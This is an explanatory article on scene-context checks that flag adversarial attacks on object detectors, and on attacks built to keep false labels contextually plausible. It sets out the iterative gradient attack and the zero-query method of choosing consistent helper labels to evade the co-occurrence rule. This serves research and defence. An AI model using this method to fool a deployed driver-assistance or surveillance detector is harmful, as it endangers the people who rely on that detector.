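# Scene-context consistency as a defence against adversarial examples, and the attacks that keep context plausible

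## Object detectors, adversarial changes and scene context

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image and names them. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and medical imaging tools use them. Like other neural networks, detectors are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. A few stickers on a stop sign, or pixel changes too faint to notice, can make a network label it as a speed-limit sign.

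One proposed defence is to check whether detected objects are consistent with their scene context. Certain objects tend to appear together, so a false label often doesn't fit the rest of the image. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a system that learns these regularities from ordinary images and flags detected objects that break them. Members of the same team, at the University of California, Riverside, soon designed attacks to evade such systems. The main experiments on both the defence and the attacks date from 2020 to 2022 and used the detectors of that time.

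### What a detector outputs

An image classifier gives one label for a whole picture, while an object detector returns a list of objects, each with a rectangular box, a label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a street photograph, the list might include a car at 0.97, a person at 0.91 and a stop sign at 0.88.

Much of the work on context checks uses Faster R-CNN, a detector that works in two stages. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the first stage. A stack of network layers turns the image into a grid of numerical features, and a small network slides over this grid. At each position there are nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes. For each box, the small network outputs corrections to the edges and an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box holds any kind of object. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gives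 about 20,000 reference boxes. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000, and in the standard set-up at most the 300 best, called region proposals, go to the second stage.

The second stage comes from an earlier detector, Fast R-CNN (Girshick, 2015). It uses the features inside each proposed region to compute a probability for every object category and for a catch-all "background" category. It also outputs a refined box for each object category. The probability of a category serves as the confidence score. One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet skip the separate proposal step, but their output has the same form.

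A single object usually receives several overlapping proposals, so an attacker has to change the label on all of them. The features inside a box also depend on pixels outside it because, as Li and colleagues point out, the area that influences a feature grows with each layer until it covers the entire image. A detector therefore already uses some context without any separate check, and a change in one corner of a picture can alter a label in another.

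Faster R-CNN is old for an object detector, but the survey *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice where accuracy matters most. Its continued use is not evidence that newer detectors would respond to the same attacks in the same way.

### How an attack moves the pixels

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. A gradient-based attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase or a small decrease brings the output closer to what the attacker wants. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into a simple repeated step:

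$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{\, x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y^{*})\right) \right\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y^{*}$ the output the attacker wants, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount. The clipping function then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original and within the valid range of 0 to 255. With a budget of 10 levels, a value that starts at 120 can end anywhere between 110 and 130, and one that starts at 4 can end between 0 and 14. Kurakin and colleagues changed values by one level per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives about a dozen at that budget. If the attacker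 wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, the minus sign becomes a plus and the true label replaces $y^{*}$.

The procedure goes by several names. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) uses "basic iterative method" and "I-FGSM" as synonyms. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites the observation that the method is equivalent to projected gradient descent (PGD) under a per-pixel limit. Papers on context checks use both I-FGSM and PGD.

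In an attack on a detector, $y^{*}$ lists the categories, locations and confidence scores that the attacker wants the detector to output. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) uses such a list, so a single run of the formula pushes several objects towards new labels at once. All the changes have to fit within one perturbation budget.

Papers use different budgets, which affects how much their results mean. Kurakin and colleagues first tried budgets from 2 to 128 levels, then kept to 16 or below in their remaining experiments because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all. Cai and colleagues report results for budgets from 10 to 50, and the upper end of that range applies to an attacker who is less concerned about being noticed.

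An adversarial patch, by contrast, is a visible printed or pasted pattern that covers a small area, where the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. Most large experiments only simulate patches. Li and colleagues, for example, added their stickers to the image files digitally, and note that this favours the attacker, who doesn't have to account for how a camera captures the pattern.

### What attackers want and what they know

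Researchers distinguish three attack goals. A mis-categorisation attack changes an object's label, for example by making the detector label a stop sign (the victim object) as a "speed-limit sign" (the target label). A hiding attack removes an object from the detector's output, either by pushing its confidence below the reporting cut-off or by making "background" its most probable category. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object where there is only background.

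The attack goals differ in how likely they are to violate scene context. Mis-categorisation and appearing attacks both make the detector report an object that may not belong in the scene. Hiding attacks remove an object, which Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *ADC* generally breaks no contextual rule; crossings without stop signs, for example, are common.

The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters. A gray-box attacker knows the design but not the parameters, and has to train a stand-in copy. A black-box attacker knows neither, and typically relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples built against one model to fool another. Cai and colleagues study the hardest black-box case, in which the attacker submits one image and receives no feedback.

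The two papers use "white-box" for different kinds of attacker. Li and colleagues say that they assume a strong white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the detector and its training data, but their attacker does not try to satisfy the context check. In the white-box experiments of Yin and colleagues, the attacker also knows the check and designs the image to pass it, which makes the attack adaptive. A defence that stops the attacker Li and colleagues assume may therefore do little against an adaptive one.

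### The stop sign at the crossing

The standard illustration comes from Li and colleagues. A stop sign stands at a road junction, near a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate. An attacker alters the sign so that the detector labels it a speed-limit sign, but the surroundings still suit a stop sign. A person would find a real speed-limit sign odd there, and the defence tries to reproduce that reaction. Amit Roy-Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors, says in Route Fifty's *What’s wrong with this picture?* that anything out of place should trigger the defence, even if the attacker has changed only one part of the image.

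Scene context covers more than which objects appear together. Li and colleagues separate four relations:

- between overlapping regions of the same object, which should all receive the same label;
- between one object and another, including their relative position and size;
- between an object and the background next to it;
- between an object and the scene as a whole.

A context check turns some of these relations into a number. Write $c$ for the label the detector has given a region and $z$ for whatever the check takes into account about the surroundings. The check computes a suspicion score $S(c, z)$, which is high when the label fits badly, and raises an alarm if

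$$S(c, z) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the defender chooses. A whole image counts as suspicious if any of its regions crosses the threshold.

The designs differ mainly in $z$. It can be just the other labels on the detector's list, which the check looks up in a co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often each pair of labels appears in the same image. It can also be a context profile, a set of internal features that describe a region and its links to other regions. A yes-or-no rule also fits the scheme, with a score of 0 or 1.

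An alarm does not restore the right label. It also does not prove an attack, since an unfamiliar but genuine scene can score high too. Real streets vary more than the example, and a speed-limit sign may well stand within sight of a crossing.

The example is also more an illustration than an experiment. Researchers usually test these checks on two image collections. One has no road-sign categories, and the other has stop signs but no speed-limit signs. In a case study by Li and colleagues, the detector mislabelled all 1,000 altered stop signs, but it could only assign labels from the categories it was trained on.

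### How much context a picture holds

The PASCAL VOC dataset has 20 categories, including person, car, sofa and sheep, but no road signs. MS COCO, short for "common objects in context", includes stop signs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) planned 91 categories but released 80. They dropped "street sign", for example, because it was ambiguous and difficult to label. COCO remains a common benchmark, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) recommends it for training models to understand complex scenes.

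| | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Object categories in use | 20 | 80 |
| Objects per image, on average | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Categories per image, on average | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Images with only one category | over 60% | 10% |

Lin and colleagues treat such counts as an estimate of how much contextual information an image contains, and they set out to collect images with higher counts. A search for "dog" tends to return a large dog in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and found pictures with many other objects.

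The number of objects in a picture matters a lot to a context check. If there is only one object, a check that compares labels has nothing to compare. If there are eight, a false label has to be consistent with the other seven, and an attacker who wants to change those too has more work to do. Because VOC images often contain few objects, a defence can look weak on VOC and an attack can look strong.

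The averages do not always describe the images used in an experiment. Cai et al. used 500 test images from each collection, all with two to six objects. On COCO, Li et al. and Yin et al. used only the 11 categories with the most examples.

### Counting successes

An attack on a detector with a context check has to do two things, and the usual measures count them separately or together.

| Measure | Out of | Share in which |
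|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | all attempts | the detector gives the attacker's output, alarm or no alarm |
| Bypass rate | attempts that fool the detector | the check raises no alarm |
| Joint success rate | all attempts | the detector gives the attacker's output and the check raises no alarm |
| False positive rate | clean images, or clean regions | the check raises an alarm |

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, with a fooling rate of 90% and a bypass rate of 20%. The detector gives the wrong output 900 times, and the context check misses 180 of these. The joint success rate is therefore 18%, the product of the two rates. Yin and colleagues measured similar rates on VOC for an ordinary mis-categorisation attack that ignored the context check. Its fooling rate was 97.02% and its bypass rate was 19.92%, which gives a joint success rate of about 19%.

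Papers use "fooling rate" in two senses, so their figures are not always directly comparable. Yin and colleagues use it as in the table. Cai and colleagues use it for a joint success rate, counting an attempt only if the victim object receives the target label and the image passes the context check. They report 30.4% for an attack that ignores context, on Faster R-CNN with VOC images and a budget of 10. Much of the gap between this figure and the 97.02% above probably comes from the different ways of counting, though the test images and attack settings also differed.

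False positive rates need the same care. Yin and colleagues set their threshold so that one clean image in ten raises an alarm, while Li and colleagues count false positives by region. If a check wrongly flagged 0.1% of regions, and its errors were independent, about 26% of images with 300 regions would raise at least one false alarm. Overlapping regions tend to share errors, so the true figure would be lower, but it can't be calculated from the regional rate alone.

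Many papers also report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a check gives a random attacked input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calculating the ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but deploying the check does. In Li and colleagues' stop-sign case study, the check caught 93% of the altered signs at a false positive rate of 10% per region, and 54% at a rate of 0.1%.

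None of these measures shows how difficult the attack was. An attack on an undefended detector lowers one loss, while a context check adds a second condition that the attacker has to meet with the same pixels and the same perturbation budget. This could make attacks much harder, because a false speed-limit sign may require changes to the street around it, and each altered object has to fit the others as well. The condition could also be easy to meet, if the attacker only has to add a term to the existing optimisation.

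## Checking whether the detected labels belong together

The simplest context checks use only the detector's final list of labels and boxes. If an attacker makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the check receives something like "speed-limit sign, car, person" with three boxes, and tests whether that combination is plausible. The same check can work with many detectors because it needs nothing from inside them.

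### Counting pairs of labels

A co-occurrence matrix has one row and one column for each label. To fill it in, the defender goes through a collection of labelled photos and, for each photo, adds one to the cell of every pair of labels in it. This is the result for an invented collection of 1,000 photos with five labels, leaving out pairs of identical labels:

| | person | car | stop sign | boat | cow | Row sum |
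|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **person** | – | 300 | 38 | 112 | 50 | 500 |
| **car** | 300 | – | 60 | 25 | 15 | 400 |
| **stop sign** | 38 | 60 | – | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| **boat** | 112 | 25 | 2 | – | 1 | 140 |
| **cow** | 50 | 15 | 0 | 1 | – | 66 |

The next step is to divide each count by the sum of its row. If $G(i,j)$ is the count for labels $i$ and $j$, the normalised entry is

$$\bar{G}(i,j) = \frac{G(i,j)}{\sum_k G(i,k)}$$

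The stop-sign row becomes 0.38 for person, 0.60 for car, 0.02 for boat and 0 for cow. Cai and colleagues call each entry the conditional probability of seeing label $j$ when label $i$ is present, but it is label $j$'s share of all the pairs that include label $i$. If 80 of the 1,000 photos contain a stop sign and 60 of those 80 also contain a car, the probability of a car given a stop sign is 75%, not 60%. The shares in a row have to add up to 1, but the true probabilities don't have to, because one photo can contain both a car and a person.

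Neither the counts nor the shares show whether two labels appear together more often than chance would produce. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark of how much detectors depend on context, uses a measure that does, called normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\ln p(a,b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of photos that contain $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. The value is 0 if the two are independent, positive if they tend to appear together and negative if they tend not to. *ContextShift* applies this measure to objects and types of scene, but it works equally well for two objects. If 600 of the invented photos contain a person and 350 contain a car, then stop sign and car score 0.27, while stop sign and person score −0.07. The 38 photos with a stop sign and a person are slightly fewer than chance would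 give, since people are in most of the photos.

### Requiring every pair to be familiar

Cai and colleagues turn the matrix into a yes-or-no rule, using the counts before normalisation. A list of labels is consistent only if every pair of labels on it has appeared together more than $\eta$ times in the training photos:

$$G(c_i, c_j) > \eta \quad \text{for every pair of different labels } c_i, c_j \text{ on the list}$$

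They also express this rule as a graph. Each label is a point, and a line joins two labels if their count exceeds $\eta$. The labels on a consistent list form a fully connected subgraph, in which a line joins every pair.

Suppose a photo of a road junction shows a person, a car and a stop sign, and $\eta$ is 5. The three pairs of labels have counts of 300, 38 and 60, all above $\eta$, so the list passes. An attacker then makes the detector label the car a "boat". Person and boat have a count of 112, and person and stop sign still have 38, but boat and stop sign have only 2. The check raises an alarm because the line between boat and stop sign is missing, and one missing line is enough.

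The outcome depends on $\eta$, as a third photo shows. It is a genuine picture of a harbour car park with a person, a car and a boat.

| $\eta$ | Junction, car relabelled "boat" (lowest count 2) | Harbour, unaltered (lowest count 25) | Junction, unaltered (lowest count 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | passes: missed attack | passes | passes |
| 5 | alarm | passes | passes |
| 30 | alarm | false alarm | passes |
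| 40 | alarm | false alarm | false alarm |

At $\eta = 0$, two training photos of boats on trailers are enough to let the attack through. Raising $\eta$ catches the attack but also rejects genuine scenes that are less common, starting with those that contain rare labels. The stop sign, for example, is in only 80 photos, so none of its counts can exceed 80, however typical the combination. False alarms occur even at the lowest setting, $\eta = 0$, where a real cow beside a real stop sign fails the check.

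Longer lists give the rule more chances to catch a false label, but also more chances to flag an unaltered list by mistake. Eight different labels form 28 pairs. A false label appears in seven of them, any of which could expose it, but in an unaltered list any of the 28 could be unfamiliar. Because the rule examines only pairs, it can accept three labels that have never all appeared in one photo. It also ignores size and position, a limitation that Cai and colleagues acknowledge.

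### How well plain co-occurrence performed

Li and colleagues tested a more graded version as a baseline for SCEME, their check on the detector's internal features. The baseline takes the 20 regions Faster R-CNN is most confident about and links the region being checked to each of the others. It combines the detector's class probabilities for each region with the co-occurrence statistics from the training photos to estimate how the region's reported label relates to the other labels in the image. The further this estimate is from the usual relationship in the training photos, the more suspicious the region.

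They compared it with feature squeezing, a method that uses no context. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths it, then measures how much the model's output changes. A large change suggests that the original output depended on a delicate perturbation. The ROC-AUC values for mis-categorisation attacks were:

| | Digital changes, VOC | Digital changes, COCO | Simulated stickers, VOC | Simulated stickers, COCO |
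|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence baseline | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.810 | 0.546 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.779 | 0.699 |

The co-occurrence baseline did better than feature squeezing in only one of the four tests. With stickers on COCO it was close to chance, even though COCO images contain more objects and so more context. This may be partly because Li and colleagues tested mislabelling on COCO towards only a few categories, mostly common ones such as person, car and chair, which fit into many scenes. Some test images also had only one object, so the baseline had nothing to compare.

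The baseline has no figures for hiding or appearing attacks because Li and colleagues could not compute co-occurrence statistics for "background". This is a limit of the baseline's design, and another kind of label check can respond to an appearing attack because the attack adds a label to the detector's list.

### Describing the scene as a sentence

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, replaced the table of pairs with a language model. The Riverside group, which also wrote the attack paper *ADC*, noticed that a list of detected objects resembles a sentence, and that language models are good at learning which words go together.

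Their check first translates the detector's output into an artificial language, SCENE-Lang. It divides the image into a three-by-three grid of numbered cells. Each detected object becomes one word, which combines its label with the number of the cell containing the centre of its box. This gives a vocabulary of 180 words for the 20 categories of VOC and 720 for the 80 categories of COCO. The words appear in order of cell number. If the cells are numbered row by row from the top left, the junction might become "stop sign 3, car 4, person 5". Since the cells are large, a box that shifts slightly usually produces the same word.

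The sentence then goes to SCENE-BERT, a six-layer model of the same type as the language model BERT. Yin and colleagues trained it to predict hidden words in a sentence from the remaining words. They built the training sentences from the correct labels in VOC and COCO, so training required no adversarial examples.

To score an image, the check hides each word in turn and reads off the confidence that SCENE-BERT gives to the word that was really there. The score of the whole image is the lowest of these values:

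$$\mathrm{consistency}(T) = \min_i \, f\left(t_i \mid T \text{ without } t_i\right)$$

where $T$ is the sentence, $t_i$ its $i$-th word and $f$ the model's confidence, which counts as 0 if the word is not among the predictions. A score below the threshold raises an alarm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 0.30 to the car at the junction, 0.12 to the stop sign and 0.35 to the person. The image's score is the lowest of these, 0.12. If an attacker changes the car's label to "boat", the boat might receive 0.01. The stop sign could also fall to 0.02, because the model now predicts it from a person and a boat. The score of 0.01 triggers the alarm, but the check can't reliably identify which label the attacker changed, because the genuine stop sign also has a low value.

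SCENE-BERT needs only labels and boxes, which every object detector produces. Yin and colleagues used it with both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, a one-stage detector, without retraining either detector or the language model. The language model must, however, share the detector's set of labels. SCEME takes its features from inside Faster R-CNN and needs retraining whenever that detector changes. SCENE-BERT is also faster than SCEME because it processes the few detected objects rather than hundreds of region proposals.

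For the test, Yin and colleagues generated 10,000 attacks for each goal on each dataset, except for hiding attacks on VOC, where there were not enough objects. The attacks used the iterative gradient method with a budget of 10 levels and changed the whole image. Depending on the detector, dataset and goal, between 78% and 96% of them fooled the detector. Yin and colleagues tested SCEME only on VOC with Faster R-CNN. The ROC-AUC values, this time for whole images, were:

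| Attack goal | Dataset and detector | SCENE-BERT | Feature squeezing | SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-categorisation | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| | VOC, YOLO | 0.89 | 0.77 | – |
| | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.60 | – |
| | COCO, YOLO | 0.86 | 0.66 | – |
| Hiding | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| | VOC, YOLO | 0.74 | 0.75 | – |
| | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.74 | – |
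| | COCO, YOLO | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |
| Appearing | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| | VOC, YOLO | 0.90 | 0.79 | – |
| | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.85 | 0.60 | – |
| | COCO, YOLO | 0.88 | 0.67 | – |

On mis-categorisation and appearing attacks, SCENE-BERT is well ahead of feature squeezing everywhere. At an AUC of 0.88, though, it still ranks the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one in about one comparison in eight. Position helped, since performance on VOC fell for all three attack goals when Yin and colleagues ignored the grid cells and compared only the labels.

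SCENE-BERT's 0.88 can't be compared directly with the plain co-occurrence baseline's 0.675 because the two tests differ too much. Li and colleagues scored regions, while Yin and colleagues scored whole images and left out those with a single object. Both tests included feature squeezing, which on VOC with Faster R-CNN scored 0.724 in one and 0.53 in the other. The language model may well be the better check, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

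The attacker in this experiment knew the detector but did not try to satisfy the check. Yin and colleagues used only one method of changing pixels because the check uses only the resulting labels and boxes. Since the check does not restrict the pixels directly, an attacker who knows about it can pass with any image that makes the detector output a plausible list.

### Blind spots

If a detector finds only one object in an image, the list of labels contains no pairs, so it automatically passes Cai and colleagues' rule. SCENE-BERT has a similar problem because hiding the only word leaves no context from which to predict it. Researchers can exclude such images from experiments, but cameras in use will keep producing them.

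Some labels go with almost everything. People, for example, appear on streets, beaches and farms, and in kitchens. In the invented table, "person" has a count of at least 38 with every other label, so an attacker who turns any object into a "person" passes the check for most reasonable values of $\eta$. Detecting a person also gives little evidence about which other labels belong.

A recent experiment suggests that co-occurrence counts alone can carry little information. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each of a set of COCO photos with an object from a randomly chosen category. They then tested several methods of predicting the original object's category. Ranking the 80 categories by how often they occur with the other objects in the scene gave the right answer in 1.54% of cases, compared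 with 1.25% for guessing. A model that used the image itself reached 16.32%. The counts may still be useful for a context check, because rejecting a wrong object is easier than naming the right one.

A context check can miss an attack when the wrong label happens to fit the scene. SCENE-BERT missed an attack that turned a person into a "horse", because the resulting labels, a person and a horse, are an ordinary combination. It also missed one that turned a keyboard into a "laptop" beside another laptop. Such coincidences aren't rare. Yang and colleagues used three vision-language models to judge whether each replacement object suited its scene in location, size and the objects around it. The models' judgements agreed on 73,929 images, and in 9,050 of those (about 12%) the randomly chosen object fitted.

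Far more attacks pass under the pair rule. The attack by Cai and colleagues that ignores context picks its false labels at random. Against Faster R-CNN, with the attacker knowing the detector, its joint success rate (the share of attempts that both fooled the detector and passed the check) stayed below 37% on VOC at every budget. On COCO it was 39.6% at a budget of 10 and between 52% and 60% at budgets from 20 to 50. The rate may be higher on COCO because each photo contains more categories, which leaves fewer pairs that have never occurred together. At a fixed $\eta$, additional training photos can add permitted pairs but not remove any.

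**Hidden objects.** If every pair of objects on a list is familiar, removing an object leaves only familiar pairs, so the pair rule can't detect the removal at any setting of $\eta$. SCENE-BERT sometimes can, as in Yin and colleagues' example of a watch with neither a person nor a table nearby. But if one person vanishes from a group, the rest of the sentence makes as much sense as before. This accounts for the ROC-AUC of 0.55 on COCO, where most images have plenty of other objects.

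Yin and colleagues argue that an attack which fits the context is likely to do less harm, since a vehicle that labels a bus as a "car" will still avoid hitting it. That holds for some mislabellings, but an attack could also hide a pedestrian in front of the vehicle and leave a list of labels that is still plausible.

These checks also flag genuine scenes. SCENE-BERT flagged an unaltered photo of a cow and a boat, which rarely or never appeared together in its training data. Newer models still have this problem. Yang and colleagues asked a small vision-language model whether objects in 2,000 ordinary COCO photos belonged with their neighbours. It answered correctly in 89% of cases before special training and 87% after. Every object did belong, so all the errors were false alarms. When they used context to help locate faked objects, they kept location and size but dropped co-occurrence. They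 point out that in a picture with only an apple and a traffic light, either could seem out of place.

A survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), is more favourable and describes co-occurrence relationships as a highly effective defence. The results above support this only for attacks that produce odd combinations of labels. The survey adds that the attacker has to know what the defender counts as context, but when the defender builds the co-occurrence table from a public dataset such as COCO, an attacker can count the same pairs.

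### Scene graphs and second opinions

Some newer checks still judge a written description of the scene, but use a general-purpose language model to do it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) turned an object detector's output into text and asked several models whether unusual driving scenes were anomalous. Most of the models flagged most of the scenes, as a human driver would. But their answers differed even when the descriptions were identical, and one model called every scene anomalous. The detector also sometimes named the wrong object or one that wasn't there, and the language models had only the text made from its output.

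Other checks enrich the description itself. A scene graph lists the objects in an image together with the relations between them, such as "on", "has" or "near". Yang, Kerce and Fekri (2022), in *LOGICDEF*, learned logical rules from such graphs. One rule says that something which has a door and is on tracks is a train:

$$\text{Train}(X) \leftarrow \text{Has}(X,Y) \wedge \text{Door}(Y) \wedge \text{On}(X,Z) \wedge \text{Tracks}(Z)$$

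If a patch makes the classifier label the train a "cat", the rule exposes the mistake and suggests the correct label, and a person can read the reason. LOGICDEF added 297 rules from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. Against patches, it recovered 97% of the accuracy the classifier had without an attack. However, the test conditions favoured the defence, because the system received the true position of every object and the attacker targeted one object's label without trying to corrupt the rest of the graph.

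Relations can also reveal attacks that change no label. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) considers a vehicle with a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An attacker who tampers with the LiDAR data can move a detected car more than 40 metres along the line of sight while its box still matches the one in the camera image. Hallyburton and Pajic build a scene graph from each sensor and compare the two. In a simulated street scene, the attack changed the position of a van relative to a truck in the LiDAR graph but not in the camera graph. They present this as a feasibility study, so it doesn't establish how often the comparison would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

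Hidden objects are easier to detect if the check can compare the scene with something other than general regularities. *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (2025) compares each new view with a stored graph of the same scene, so it can detect that an object has disappeared. This method suits a headset in a familiar room better than a car on a new road.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of an object detector and an instance-segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel, on the same image. A consistency score measures how closely the two models agree on which objects are present, where they are and what their labels are. Clean images score higher than attacked ones. The check doesn't depend on whether the objects plausibly belong together, so it can work on an image with a single object.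 It can also reveal an object hidden from the detector if the segmentation model still detects it. In the paper's main illustration, the perturbation targeted the detector. An attacker who knows about the check would have to include the segmentation model in the optimisation and fool both models in the same way.

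## Changing several labels at once to pass a label check

The false "boat" at the junction triggered an alarm because it created one unfamiliar pair, boat and stop sign. An attacker can remove that pair by changing the stop sign's label too, but the new label must be one that appears near boats, and the attacker must produce both false labels within the same perturbation budget.

The Riverside group tested this idea in two papers, both with Zikui Cai as first author. The 2021 attack changes other objects to make the victim object easier to mislabel, and it faces no explicit context check. The 2022 attack must pass a check that every pair of labels is familiar, and it gets only one attempt.

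### Helper objects

Detectors already use context internally, so changing the surroundings can make a false label easier to produce. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) bases an attack on this. To get a car labelled as a "boat", the attack also changes the labels of other objects in the picture, called helper objects, to things that usually appear near boats.

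The attacker first learns from labelled photos what usually appears near what, and stores the result in three graphs. In each graph a point stands for a label, and the line between two points holds a different fact about the pair:

- in the co-occurrence graph, how often the two labels appear in the same image;
- in the distance graph, how far apart the two objects usually are;
- in the size graph, how large one object usually is when the other is present.

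The attacker chooses a helper's label by drawing at random from the target label's row of the co-occurrence table. With the invented table of five labels and "boat" as the target, the helper becomes a "person" in 80% of draws, a "car" in 18%, and a "stop sign" or "cow" in the remaining 2%. If the photo has no spare object to change, the attacker can make the detector report a new one in the background, using the distance and size graphs as a guide to where to put its box and how big to make it.

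The attacker first submits an image that changes only the victim object and checks the detector's output. If the victim hasn't received the target label, the attacker submits an image that also changes one helper, then adds one more helper with each further attempt. The attacker can make up to five queries, according to a summary by UC Riverside (2022). That is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that feedback-based attacks often need, but the attacker still needs access to the detector's output.

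For the main test, they built the altered images against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, then submitted them to detectors that had played no part in the optimisation. One was RetinaNet and another was DETR, which uses the transformer architecture. These are the fooling rates on VOC at a budget of 10:

| | Attempts per image | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim object only | apparently one | 13.8% | 9.6% |
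| Victim and random helpers | several | 19.4% | 17.4% |
| Victim and helpers chosen by context | several | 22.6% | 20.2% |

Random helpers account for most of the improvement. They add 5.6 points on RetinaNet and 7.8 on DETR. Choosing the helpers by context adds another 3.2 and 2.8 points, respectively. With 500 test images, the gain from context is about 15 images per detector. Chance alone might produce a difference that small, although it is in the same direction on both detectors.

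The improvement from random helpers is also hard to interpret, because the baseline seems to have had fewer attempts. The paper's supplement defines the victim-only attack as one that allows no helpers. Each attempt after the first adds a new helper, so this definition implies a single attempt. The version with random helpers adds them one by one, so it gets the same retries as the version guided by context. The increase from 13.8% to 19.4% could therefore come from the helpers or from trying again with a slightly different goal. A victim-only attack with equally many attempts, each from a different random starting point, would have separated the two explanations.

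UC Riverside's summary describes the altered objects as contextually consistent and hard for context-aware detectors to catch. The experiment doesn't test this, because none of the detectors ran a context check. A helper label that suits the target can also clash with objects the attacker has left alone. If the attacker turns the car at the junction into a "boat" and a bystander into a "car", the stop sign remains and the pair rule still raises an alarm.

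### Learning the context from public photos

To pass a context check, an attacker needs some idea of what the defender counts as normal. Cai, Xie and colleagues compared the co-occurrence tables of VOC and COCO to see how much this varies between image collections. All 20 VOC categories also exist in COCO, so they could match the tables row by row. The correlation between matching rows was 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same pattern.

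This suggests that an attacker can learn most of the context from public data without seeing the defender's photos. But VOC and COCO are not very independent, since both teams gathered their images from Flickr. Footage from a car or a security camera might have a different pattern.

A high correlation is also little evidence that two tables agree on rare pairs, on which the pair rule depends. In the invented stop-sign row, the counts are 38 for person, 60 for car, 2 for boat and 0 for cow. If another collection gives 36, 62, 0 and 2, the correlation between the two rows is above 0.99. Yet at the threshold $\eta = 0$, the first table allows a boat near a stop sign but not a cow, and the second allows a cow but not a boat. An attacker can reduce this risk by choosing helper labels with high counts, such as "person", on which any two collections are likely to agree.

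### Planning a consistent list of labels

The 2022 attack by Cai and colleagues is "zero-query", meaning the attacker submits one image and gets no feedback. The defender applies the pair rule to whatever labels the detector reports. The paper's "fooling rates" count only attacks that both fool the detector and pass this rule.

Their example is a street scene with a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. The attacker wants the crosswalk to be labelled "boat". Changing only that label gives "person, boat, stop sign", which fails the check because boats and stop signs don't appear together in the training photos. Changing the stop sign to "water" as well gives "person, boat, water". All three pairs are familiar, so the "person" label can stay. The example is only an illustration, since neither VOC nor COCO has "crosswalk" or "water" as an object category.

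To produce such a plan automatically, the attacker starts with the target label $t$ and collects every label that appears with it often enough:

$$T = \{\, j : G(j,t) > \eta \,\}$$

where $G$ is the table of co-occurrence counts. Each of the other objects in the scene then receives a label from $T$. The simpler version of the attack picks these labels at random.

The more elaborate version takes into account that some changes are easier than others. Turning a horse into a cow, for example, may need a much smaller change than turning it into a bottle. Cai and colleagues measure this in advance and store the results in a "perturbation success probability matrix". Its entry $M(a,b)$ is the probability that the attack can turn an object labelled $a$ into one labelled $b$, for a given detector, perturbation budget and attack method. For an object whose current label is $a$, the attacker chooses

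$$b^{*} = \arg\max_{b \in T} M(a,b)$$

which is the label in $T$ that is easiest to achieve.

For example, suppose the attacker wants the car in the junction photo to be labelled "boat". The photo also contains a person and a stop sign. In the invented table from the previous section, the labels that go with "boat" at $\eta = 5$ are person (112) and car (25). The person can keep its label, but the stop sign's label has to change because its count with boat is only 2. If the success matrix gives 40% for changing "stop sign" to "person" and 70% for "car", the attacker chooses "car", and the list becomes "person, boat, car".

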